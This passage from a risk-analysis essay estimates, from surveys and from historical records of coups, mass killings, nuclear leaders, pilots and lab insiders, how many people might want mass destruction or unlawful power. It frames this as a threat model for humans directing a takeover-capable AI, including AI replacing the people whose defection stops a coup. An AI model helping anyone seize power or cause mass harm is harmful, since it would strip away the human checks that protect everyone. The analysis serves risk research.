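The share of people with a need for chaos depends on where researchers set the cutoff. An early version of the work, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, found that chaotic motives had "some hold" on up to 40 percent of Americans. In *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*, Young and Arceneaux put high scorers at less than 15 percent.

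Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, used a statistical method that groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, so they did not have to choose a cut-off. They applied it to about 5,000 people each in the United States and Britain and over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia, and found four groups.

| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Average answer on the death of most of humanity (1–7) |
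|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.7 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.1 |

Rebuilders lean towards tearing institutions down but take little pleasure in destruction. The High Chaos group looks much more worrying because its members agree with all seven statements, including the one about the death of most of humanity. Some of these answers may not be sincere, though. Agreeing with any of the statements indicates a desire for chaos, so a bored respondent who ticks 6 for every one would also be placed in the High Chaos group.

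To check whether people were agreeing with statements regardless of content, Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order, and the distribution of scores barely changed. But the check is weak for the top few percent. Someone who ticks 6 for all nine statements still averages 5.1, a very high score, after the researchers reverse the two new ones.

The Medium Chaos group is larger than the High Chaos group in all four countries, but its answers are even more doubtful. Its members tend to choose the midpoint on other questions too, and in the US and Britain they often admit to not taking surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set the group aside for this reason.

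Polls on single statements also give different results. In September 2024, 21 percent of American adults agreed that when they think about the country's political and social institutions, they cannot help thinking "just let them all burn", according to MPR News (2024). Five months later, 29 percent agreed with a nearly identical statement, according to Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* (2025). Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the president changed between the two polls. Fewer adults supported burning society itself. Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea that American society should be torn down* (2025) found that 14 percent of adults agreed with the idea, including 4 percent of all adults who strongly agreed.

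Support for the death of most of humanity seems to be even lower, at least among German speakers. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) reports answers from 817 people recruited online. The average answer to the statement supporting such deaths was 1.6 out of 7, and the most common answer was the lowest possible. In Young and Arceneaux's survey of 1,600 Americans, fewer than 20 percent agreed.

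Someone who sincerely agrees with this statement admits only to having a fantasy. The imagined disaster leaves some survivors, which resembles what RISE hoped for in Chicago, but nobody causes it, plans it or prepares for it.

### Dark traits

Personality psychologists measure people's readiness to hurt others, regardless of those people's views on society. *What is malevolence?*, a long review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, collects their results. Four "dark traits" get most of the attention: sadism (pleasure in others' suffering), psychopathy (callousness and recklessness), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others), and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). People who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists combine them into a single "dark factor", which they measure with a 16-statement questionnaire.

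More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries completed this questionnaire for a study of political preferences. Of these, 6.4 percent strongly agreed and another 10.3 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two, and about 12 percent denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. These percentages are not weighted to match each country's population.

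Agreeing with the statement about hell is weak evidence of a wish for mass destruction. A respondent may take "some people" to mean a violent former husband or the soldiers who burned down a village, and one who doesn't believe in hell gives up nothing by agreeing. The questionnaire's designers put the item under a trait that includes resentment and making excuses for one's own immoral impulses, not under sadism.

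A second figure in the review comes from a different group, the more than two million people who took the test on the website DarkFactor.org. About 3 percent of them scored at least 4 out of 5, which is the score someone would get by giving the "dark" answer to all 16 statements without ever choosing the strongest option. *What is malevolence?* describes such answers as concerning in anyone with significant influence over transformative AI.

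These visitors chose to test their own dark side, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Some presumably came because they suspected they had one, and others may have tried out extreme answers to see the result. If high scorers were three times as likely as other people to visit the site, a true share of 1 percent would show up as 3 percent. If they were only a third as likely, a true share of about 8.5 percent would show up as 3 percent. Testing two million visitors instead of two thousand reduces random error but not this bias. The review argues that the visitors are probably more representative than most samples in psychology. That may be true, but it is a low standard because those samples consist largely of students and paid online workers.

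Clinical studies choose their samples more carefully, but their results still depend heavily on definitions. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults in Western countries, put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5 percent, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 7.9. With a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour, it was 1.2 percent. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, 6.2 percent met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder when only one symptom had to cause problems in the person's life. The rate fell to 1.0 percent when every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause problems.

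If even 1.2 percent of the world's adults are psychopathic, that is about 70 million people, and almost none of them attempt mass murder. Having dark personality traits is very different from wanting humanity dead, though such traits may make a person more dangerous once they hold power.

### Questions about ending humanity

Nobody seems to have run a sound survey asking a representative sample whether they would end humanity if they could. The closest thing is an informal poll on the internet forum LessWrong, *thought experiment given a button to terminate all humanity*. In one version, which described untold suffering followed by an Earth without life, two readers said they would go ahead and three said they would not. We can learn practically nothing about other people from five volunteers on a forum whose members enjoy thought experiments.

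YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a much larger poll, asked roughly half of its 1,112 American adults to imagine that everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. Everyone lives if more than half press blue, but only those who pressed red live if fewer than half do. Blue was chosen by 64 percent and red by 19 percent. Choosing red does not require ill will, because it guarantees the chooser's survival and nobody would die if everyone chose it.

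David Althaus, who researches the long-term dangers of malevolent people, has studied extreme retribution more directly. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that included the statement that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people. Between 11 and 14 percent agreed in the United States, Britain and Pakistan. Some of them may only have been expressing a strong sense of justice. Those who meant it literally want certain people kept alive to suffer for a very long time, so their agreement isn't evidence that they want everyone dead. This attitude would be most dangerous in someone with unchecked power over others.

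### Why a poll cannot find one person in a million

Suppose one person in a million sincerely wants to kill everyone, and a pollster asks a million people whether they do. One person says yes and means it. If 2 percent of the rest say yes carelessly or as a joke, they add about 20,000 false answers. The pollster reports that 2 percent of people want to kill everyone, though only about one in 20,000 of the yes answers is sincere.

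If *p* is the true rate and *e* is the rate of false yeses, roughly *p* / (*p* + *e*) of all yeses are sincere. False yeses matter little when the attitude is common. If *p* is 10 percent and *e* is 2 percent, about five in six yeses are sincere. But when *p* is far below *e*, nearly all yeses come from people who answered carelessly or as a joke.

An error rate of 2 percent is not a pessimistic assumption. *What is malevolence?* allows for around 4 percent insincere answers to its question about suffering. Bertrams and Krispenz had 825 complete responses after removing duplicates. Five people failed an attention check that told them which answer to select, and three more admitted that they had not taken part seriously. These eight people made up about 1 percent of respondents in a paid academic study, and the check can miss others because someone answering at random passes it one time in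 five.

Careless respondents can inflate the figure without meaning to agree. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from SIOP, a society of industrial psychologists, explains that inattentive respondents as a group score closer to the midpoint of a scale than attentive ones do. The midpoint is far too high for a statement that almost everyone rejects. Three of the seven options on the need for chaos scale express agreement, so someone who picks at random agrees 43 percent of the time. But random answers alone would produce the 14 percent who would burn society down only if about a third of the sample answered that way, so most of that agreement is probably real, however respondents understood the words.

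A bigger sample hardly helps with the rarest wishes. If the true rate of omnicidal wishes were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the poll would show 2.01 percent instead of 2.00. Telling these results apart would take about eight million respondents, even if the pollster knew that the rate of false yeses was exactly 2 percent. Nobody knows that rate so precisely, and a few more joke answers than usual would raise the poll's result as much as a hundredfold rise in the number of people who want everyone dead.

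Attention checks and follow-up questions would remove some of the false answers, but even if they removed 99 percent, 200 would remain for each sincere one. An interviewer could then talk to all 201 people, but would still have to work out which one was sincere.

*What is malevolence?* argues that surveys probably understate cruel wishes, because people have more reason to hide them than to invent them. This is plausible for a wish that one person in ten holds, but lying would make no visible difference to the result for a wish that one in a million holds. If nine out of ten such people lied, the reported figure would fall by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

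According to the poll, at most about 2 percent of people sincerely hold such a wish and are willing to admit it. Two percent of the world's population is 160 million people, which is 20,000 times as many as Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual implies.

### From attitude to act

Surveys work for common attitudes, so researchers can compare what people approve of with what they do. Attack counts suggest that Americans who think political violence is sometimes justified commit fewer than one attack a year per million people. Even at one per million, 25,000 people who approved of violence for forty years would commit one attack between them.

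The 4 percent of American adults who strongly agree that they want to burn society down number about 10 million. START counted roughly 1,000 crimes of terrorism and targeted violence a year from 2023 to 2025. Even if these 10 million people had committed all of those crimes, the rate would be only one crime a year per 10,000 people, and one that killed or injured somebody per 40,000. The true rates are lower, because many of the offenders must have had other motives.

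Questionnaires suggest a closer link between destructive wishes and actions than these counts do. In the German study, the need for chaos correlated at 0.48 with the belief that political violence can be justified, and at 0.35 with a stated willingness to support or join illegal or violent action for one's own group. But all these answers come from the same questionnaire, and people who answer carelessly can create such correlations. They score near the middle of both scales while most others score near the bottom, so the two scores appear to rise together.

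A result from Arceneaux and colleagues fits this suspicion. They asked people how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to join an illegal protest in the next few years. After adjustment for age, education, personality and ideology, the High Chaos group in the US scored 2.8 points higher than the Low Chaos group. In Britain the difference was only 0.9 points, and the Medium Chaos group, many of whom admitted they hadn't answered seriously, scored as high as the High Chaos group.

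Some people who agree with the statement don't mean it literally, which explains part of the gap between attitude and act. Another part exists because the feeling passes. When researchers gave the same people the need for chaos scale twice, five weeks to ten months apart, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so a fair number of people had moved up or down. The rest of the gap exists because violence is dangerous and takes effort and skill.

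This last part of the gap shrinks when the act is easy. Sharing a rumour takes one click, and Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that people who say they would share a story often do. Their own surveys measured only stated intentions, which they acknowledge is a clear limitation. A means of mass destruction that was nearly as easy to use would remove much of what now holds back people who mean what they say, but it would not make the others mean it. Survey results would look the same whether a thousand of those 10 million Americans meant it and would use such a means, or only one.

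## How often rulers and factions seize unlawful power or kill on a mass scale

People who seize power usually have to do it in public, so they are much better documented than people with destructive wishes. Scholars have listed the coups and mass killings since the Second World War and know roughly how many states there were, so they can calculate a rate. The rate for sitting leaders is thousands of times higher than any plausible rate of attempted mass destruction among the public, although most of these leaders wanted less than total power.

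### Two counts of coups

The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, maintains the largest list of coups, the *Coup d'État Project*. The February 2026 version has 1,161 events since 1945: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. It includes coups by soldiers, rebels and dissidents, as well as some self-coups.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They started with 14 earlier lists and rejected about 800 entries. They found no evidence that 171 of these had happened. Another 167 involved no open attempt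 to take power, 153 were rebel fighting, and 52 were self-coups.

Most of the 167 were plots and rumours, which Powell and Thyne leave out because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have carried it out. Leaving out such cases makes the list more reliable but also removes real plotters whom the police caught in time. The 281 conspiracies on the longer list probably include invented plots as well as real ones, and must miss many that nobody discovered.

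The Cline Center's total also depends on how thoroughly its staff search old records. An earlier version, which ran to the end of 2023, had exactly 1,000 events. According to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of the 161 events added since then came from older lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The other 48 came from its regular yearly reviews. Nearly half of the net increase was in conspiracies, the hardest category to verify.

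Powell and Thyne's count averages 7.5 coup attempts a year. The earlier studies they compare covered 167 states for 1945–2000 and 199 for 1960–2006, which suggests a rate of about 4 attempts per 100 states in an average year. The 457 attempts took place in 94 states. More than two thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas, and under 3 percent were in Europe.

Coups have become rarer since the 1960s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 since 1950, which implies two or three attempts a year since 2010, or a little over 1 percent of states each year. They still come in bursts. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported that soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin within eight weeks in late 2025. Powell and Thyne have since recorded an attempt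 in Niger on 29 August 2026.

The rate per person is lower than the rate per state. If each state had about a hundred officers and officials senior enough to lead a coup, a rate of 4 percent per state would mean one such person in 2,500 led an attempt each year. Nobody has counted these people, so the true rate per person could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Leaders who overthrow their own governments

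The rate per person is clearer for self-coups, because a state normally has only one leader at a time. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combined eight datasets with new research and found 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. Another 90 incidents nearly met the criteria.

That is almost exactly two self-coups a year, or a yearly rate of 1.2 percent with 167 states and 1.0 percent with 199. The true rate is a little higher, because both totals include countries that became independent partway through the period, so the average year had fewer states. With an average of 140 states, for instance, the rate would be 1.4 percent. Adding the 90 near misses would raise each of these figures by about 60 percent.

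At 1 percent a year, a leader who governs for five years has about a one-in-twenty chance of attempting a self-coup. That annual rate is more than 30,000 times the highest rate in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, 0.3 attempts a year per million people. A rate for the general public would therefore be very misleading if applied to leaders. The gap doesn't show that leaders are that much more malicious than biologists, because dissolving a parliament is a far less extreme act than releasing a plague.

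A narrower definition roughly halves the count. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only attempts by leaders to stay in office past their constitutional term by unconstitutional means. There were 83 from 1945 to 2023, about one a year, and 64 succeeded.

In December 2024 the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who help compile the Colpus list of coups, wrote in Asia Times that they had found 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. A third of these came in the past decade, or about 1.5 a year. Since there are roughly a hundred democracies in the world, about 1.5 percent of elected leaders attempted a self-coup each year in that decade.

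Comparing the 46 cases with Goldsmith's 147 suggests that unelected leaders carried out about two thirds of all self-coups, though the two lists use somewhat different definitions. But autocracies made up more than half of the world's states for much of the period, so elected and unelected leaders probably carried out self-coups at similar yearly rates. By contrast, nearly three quarters of ordinary coup attempts since 1946 took place in dictatorships.

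The rate for autocrats is a poor guide to their ambitions, because a ruler who already controls the courts, parliament and army has nothing left to overthrow. Zhu finds that attempts to overstay are most common in presidential democracies and in personalist regimes, where power belongs to one individual more than to a party or an army. Long-established democracies rarely have self-coups, but Chin and Wright count one recent attempt in the United States, when Donald Trump pressured local officials and the vice-president to overturn the 2020 election result.

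In the best-known case since Goldsmith's data ends, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to occupy key institutions. All 190 members of parliament present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and it lasted only a few hours. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, Yoon acted under pressure from investigations into his wife, conspiracy theories about election fraud, and the opposition's landslide victory earlier that year.

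### Leaders who are willing but never try

More than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Chin and Wright suggest this is because presidents who do not expect to succeed probably do not try. South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol was very unusual in acting without first securing the support of his party's leaders. Only one elected leader on Chin and Wright's list stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup.

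If leaders wait for a good opportunity, the number of attempts understates the number who are willing. An attempt rate of 1 percent a year could mean that a tenth of leaders are willing and get a good opportunity once every ten years on average, or that half are willing and get one every fifty years. Most self-coups that fail do so because soldiers or party leaders defect, so AI systems that could replace those people would give willing leaders many more opportunities.

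Coup records also overstate the number of people who want unlimited power. Some plotters only want a different leader. Kim and Sudduth's data for *Political Institutions and Coups in Dictatorships* distinguish coups that change the regime from "reshuffling" coups, in which a ruling group replaces its leader but keeps the regime. Other plotters give up power after taking it. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from running.

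Plotters' stated aims are weak evidence of their real aims, because nearly all plotters promise democracy and freedom. Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea in 2021 and promised to hand it to civilians, but by December 2025 he was running for president. For this reason, Powell and Thyne gave up trying to classify plotters by their aims and used the seven-day rule instead.

Leaders' actions during a self-coup are better evidence. In democracies, more than half of attempts target the courts or the legislature, and in about 40 percent the leader tries to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. About one in five leaders suspends or annuls the constitution, which comes closest to removing every check on their power. If that share held for all self-coups, about one leader in 500 would do so in a given year. Even this figure may include leaders who wanted only to escape prosecution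 or survive a political crisis.

However, a leader can gain total power without an event that these lists would include. Hitler lawfully became chancellor in 1933, then had parliament pass a law letting the government rule without it. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, got the courts to approve another term in 2017, but Chin and Wright exclude the case because the procedure was constitutional. Goldsmith likewise separates self-coups from gradual takeovers by incumbents. The count may therefore miss people who seek total power gradually or through legal procedures, along with those who never saw an opportunity.

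### Mass killing by states

States begin mass killings about as often as their leaders attempt self-coups. The Early Warning Project (2015) at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum defines a state-led mass killing as one in which state agents intentionally kill at least 1,000 noncombatants from a discrete group in a period of sustained violence. Between 1955 and 2005, states carried out about ninety campaigns with at least 1,000 victims, or 1.8 a year. With 167 states, that is a rate of about 1 percent per state per year. The project found six new episodes from 2011 to 2014, a slightly lower rate. Three began in 2013 and none in 2014.

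A mass killing can last for decades, so many more are under way at any time than begin in a typical year. Eight countries had one in 2014. In its review of 2023, the Early Warning Project judged that the Sudanese state's killing of non-Arab peoples in Darfur, which began in 2003, was continuing. It also recorded a separate mass killing there by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. The project mostly leaves out killings by foreign invaders, so it would exclude much of the Holocaust, which German forces carried out across Europe.

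A lower death threshold captures more cases. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, require only 25 deaths in a year and found 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017, or 2.8 a year. They count killings by armed groups as well as states. But their test of intent is stricter, because the killers must single out a political, ethnic or religious group and aim to destroy it or make its members fear for the group's survival. The low threshold lets them include campaigns that peacekeepers or other outsiders may have stopped early, such as, possibly, East Timor in 1999.

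Very few of these killers tried to destroy a whole people. Butcher and colleagues think that most wanted a political result, such as driving a group out, frightening it into submission or making it a scapegoat. Counting genocides would not show how many wanted total destruction, because the usual definitions require only an intent to destroy a group "in whole or part". The number killed is also a poor measure of intent, because outsiders may stop a campaign meant to destroy a whole group, and a campaign with a narrower aim may kill hundreds of thousands.

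The clearest attempt since 1946 to kill every member of a people within reach was the murder of the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994. It might be the only such attempt among the 201 episodes under a strict definition, or one of perhaps ten under a generous one, which would mean one every seven to seventy years. The killers in Rwanda wanted a country for their own group, so they were not omnicidal, and no government is known to have set out to kill everyone, including its own supporters.

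Intent can also change after the killing has started. Ethiopia's military junta, the Derg, began executing opponents in 1976. A year later one of its leaders called for a thousand counter-revolutionaries to die for every revolutionary killed, and the violence escalated. Someone who asked the junta's members about their aims when they took power in 1974 might not have learned of any plan for mass killing.

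### Bids for world rule

There seems to be no accepted count of rulers who sought to govern the whole world, or even to rule far beyond their own region. Several rulers are well-known candidates, but the evidence about each is mixed.

| Candidate | Evidence of a global aim | Evidence of a narrower aim |
|---|---|---|
| Mongol khans, 13th century | Demanded the submission of distant rulers, including the pope, in the name of Heaven | The khans soon divided the empire and fought one another |
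| Napoleon | Conquered much of Europe and invaded Egypt and Russia | Sold France's vast Louisiana territory to the United States |
| Hitler | Some historians see a plan for a later struggle with the United States over world domination | Others think he mainly wanted an empire in Europe |
| Stalin | Led a movement that expected communism to spread worldwide | Put "socialism in one country" first and dissolved the Communist International in 1943 |
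| Islamic State | Declared a caliphate in 2014 and claimed authority over all Muslims | Most of its effort went into holding land in Iraq and Syria |

Much of the disagreement is about whether to take rulers' words literally. Kings in ancient Mesopotamia called themselves "king of the universe", a conventional title rather than a plan of conquest. An ideology may also promise that the whole world will one day live under it, even if none of its leaders expects to govern that world. Stalin could believe in the eventual victory of communism and still spend most of his time defending his own position in Moscow.

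Ambition also grows with success, so the same person could count as a regional conqueror at forty and a would-be world ruler at fifty. Most rulers never conquered enough to face the choice of whether to try to rule the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, covered about a quarter of the world's land at its height, and no single ruler had set out to build it.

Since 1900, perhaps no leader has had a definite plan to rule the world, though perhaps about a dozen have led movements that claimed worldwide authority. A few thousand people have led states in that time, so even a dozen would be well under 1 percent of them. But no leader had a realistic way to govern the whole world, just as no omnicidal individual has had a way to kill everyone. The absence of clear attempts is therefore weak evidence about what leaders would do if they directed an AI capable of taking over the world.

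### Malevolent people in power

A leader's character may matter more when nothing limits what the leader can do. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people with strong dark traits often rise to power and have had a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. It uses "malevolent" for people at the far end of the scale for these traits, such as someone who would kill former friends to secure a position or who enjoys watching torture.

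Althaus and Baumann draw their main evidence from biographies of dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. After men plotted to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. Althaus and Baumann also name Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and several others. They cite studies suggesting that people with such traits may be over-represented among leaders in business, politics and the military.

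They give two reasons to expect this. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and may be better at getting it. People who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals are also at a serious disadvantage in countries without the rule of law. Small advantages at each stage of a career would compound into a large one. If one person in a hundred had the trait and was twice as likely as anyone else to win each of five promotions, people with the trait would be 32 times as likely to reach the top and would make up about a quarter of those who did.

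Nobody has measured these advantages, and they may be much smaller, or even become disadvantages, where voters and colleagues can punish cruelty. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that journalists and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. A fair test would rate leaders' personalities before anyone knew how their rule would turn out. One study they cite found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, but American presidents don't represent the world's rulers well.

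The traits may also result from power rather than lead to it. If so, a dictator's cruelty at sixty is weak evidence of their character at thirty, and checking people's characters before they take office would miss many future tyrants. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but reply that autocrats have behaved very differently from one another. They cite Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew as relatively benevolent people who rose to power within rather autocratic systems.

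Ideology is another rival explanation. Althaus and Baumann think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities. They focus on personality partly because far more people already work against dangerous ideologies, and partly because malevolent people seem more likely to adopt such ideologies. The worst atrocities could require both factors, and it would then be impossible to divide the deaths between them.

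Rulers and armed movements have killed far more people than individuals who openly wished for humanity's end. Butcher and colleagues cite an estimate that genocide and mass killing have killed more than 84 million civilians since 1900, over 300 times as many as terrorism. Openly omnicidal attackers caused only a tiny part of the terrorism deaths. Malevolent rulers have also caused deaths without deliberate killing. Most victims of China's Great Leap Forward, for instance, died in a famine that Mao's policies caused and his indifference prolonged.

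Stalin killed far more people than Harris mainly because he had an army, a secret police and millions of officials, while Harris had guns and home-made bombs. History therefore gives good reason to worry more about malevolent rulers than about omnicidal individuals, as long as only rulers command that much force. That reason would be much weaker if ordinary people could direct a takeover-capable AI, because a person who wanted everyone dead would no longer need a state to kill on that scale.

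## How people entrusted with destructive power have behaved, including staff of AI developers

Some people's jobs give them the means to kill hundreds or millions of others. Presidents command nuclear arsenals, airline pilots control aircraft full of passengers, and microbiologists handle lethal bacteria. Their record is unusually useful because, if they don't attempt mass killing, a lack of means can't be the reason. They also resemble the people likely to be the first to direct an AI capable of takeover, whom voters or employers will have chosen for other reasons.

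### Leaders with large nuclear arsenals

By about 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps to end civilisation. No American, Soviet or Russian leader has deliberately launched them in the 66 years since. With two leaders in power at a time, that makes 132 leader-years.

If something has never happened in *n* person-years of observation, its highest plausible yearly rate is about 3/*n* under the "rule of three". At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 132 leader-years, the limit is about 2.3 percent a year.

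The true rate could be far below this limit, but the limit is not very reassuring. Even if each leader had a 1 percent chance of launching every year, there would have been a 27 percent chance of no launch since 1960. Only 21 people have held the two posts in that time, so if willingness to launch is a lasting trait, the record is compatible with as many as one leader in seven having it. Adding the leaders of the other nuclear states gives roughly 460 leader-years and lowers the yearly limit to about 0.65 percent, but most of those states' arsenals could not have ended civilisation.

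Leaders also had a strong selfish reason to hold back, because the other side would have retaliated. Their restraint is evidence that few of them wanted to die along with everyone else, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a weapon that brought them power at no risk. Harry Truman, the only leader to order nuclear attacks, did so in 1945 against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. The United States then had a nuclear monopoly until August 1949. Truman did not use it to seek world rule, although some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. This is the closest historical case to one leader having exclusive access to a decisive weapon, but it is a single case, and the early American arsenal was too small to conquer the Soviet Union.

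At least one leader seems to have been willing to accept his own country's destruction. In October 1962 Fidel Castro expected the United States to invade Cuba, and he urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear first strike on the United States if it did. Khrushchev refused. Castro said thirty years later that he had assumed Cuba would disappear in the war. He had no authority over the Soviet missiles, so a count of leaders with nuclear arsenals does not include him.

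Others have worried about leaders' states of mind. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from Richard Nixon, who was close to losing office. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch, because an American president can order one without anyone's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

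### Airline pilots

Far more people fly airliners than command nuclear arsenals, so we can estimate the rate at which pilots misuse their power, rather than only an upper limit. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators also attributed the crashes of a Royal Air Maroc flight in 1994 and a Mozambican airliner in 2013 to deliberate acts by the pilot. The three crashes killed 224 people besides the pilots who caused them.

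Several other cases are disputed. American investigators blamed a pilot's actions for the crashes of SilkAir Flight 185 in 1997 and EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999. Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion about the SilkAir crash, and Egypt blamed a mechanical fault for the EgyptAir crash. Many people suspect a deliberate act in the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014 and the crash of a China Eastern airliner in 2022. The total since 1990 is therefore between three and about seven.

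If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average over those years, they worked about 7 million pilot-years, with one murder-suicide per 1.0 to 2.3 million pilot-years, or 0.4 to 1 per million pilots each year. There were some 900 million flights over the same period, so one in 130 to 300 million ended in murder-suicide. The yearly rate per pilot is somewhat above the highest rate in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, 0.3 attempts per million people. Pilots have passed medical checks, but they don't need new skills, an accomplice or months of preparation to crash a plane.

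Nothing suggests that these pilots wanted humanity to end. Lubitz was severely depressed, apparently wanted to die, and may have cared little whether the passengers died. Someone like him might not use a weapon that killed everyone, since a smaller one would be enough to end his own life. The crashes do show that some suicidal people accept the deaths of a planeload of strangers.

Very few suicidal pilots crash an airliner deliberately. In an anonymous survey of airline pilots that Harvard researchers published in 2016, about 4 percent said they had had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks. If that share is typical, about 8,000 of 200,000 pilots have such thoughts at any time. One of them crashes an airliner every five to twelve years, or once for every 40,000 to 90,000 years that pilots spend with suicidal thoughts.

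### Laboratory and nuclear staff

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for two decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

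The FBI relied on genetic markers that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge, unexplained late nights in his laboratory before the letters were posted, and his history of mental illness. It suggested that he wanted a scare to rescue a troubled vaccine programme. The case against him has serious gaps. More than a hundred people had access to spores from the flask, and some colleagues doubted that Ivins could have produced the dry powder unnoticed. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and won a $5.8 million settlement.

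Whoever sent the 2001 anthrax letters probably had access to a laboratory, but was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible. The letters reached a handful of offices, and the first ones told readers to take penicillin, a warning that someone who wanted mass death would be unlikely to give.

Roughly 10,000 Americans have clearance to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Over 25 years, that is about 250,000 person-years, so one attack would mean a rate of 4 attacks per million people per year. Because this estimate is based on a single event, its uncertainty range is wide, from about 0.1 to 22 per million. Starting the count in the year of the attack also inflates the rate.

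Other laboratory insiders have attacked people they knew. In 1996 Diane Thompson, who worked in a Dallas hospital laboratory, gave her colleagues pastries contaminated with dysentery bacteria, and twelve of them fell ill.

Nuclear insiders have mostly wanted money or a political effect. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 and hoped to sell it to buy a refrigerator and a stove. Rodney Wilkinson bombed South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station for the African National Congress in 1982, before workers had loaded the fuel, and hurt nobody. In 2014 an insider wrecked a turbine at the Doel power station in Belgium, causing very expensive damage, but investigators never publicly named a culprit. As far as anyone knows, no nuclear insider has tried to cause mass death.

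### Who can direct the strongest AI models

AI developers' staff get access to powerful models before anyone else, and the gap between internal and public models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in April because of its hacking skills (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026), and OpenAI planned to give a similar model only to a few companies. In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger system, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). If a developer builds an AI capable of a takeover,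 the developer's staff could be the only people able to use it for months or years.

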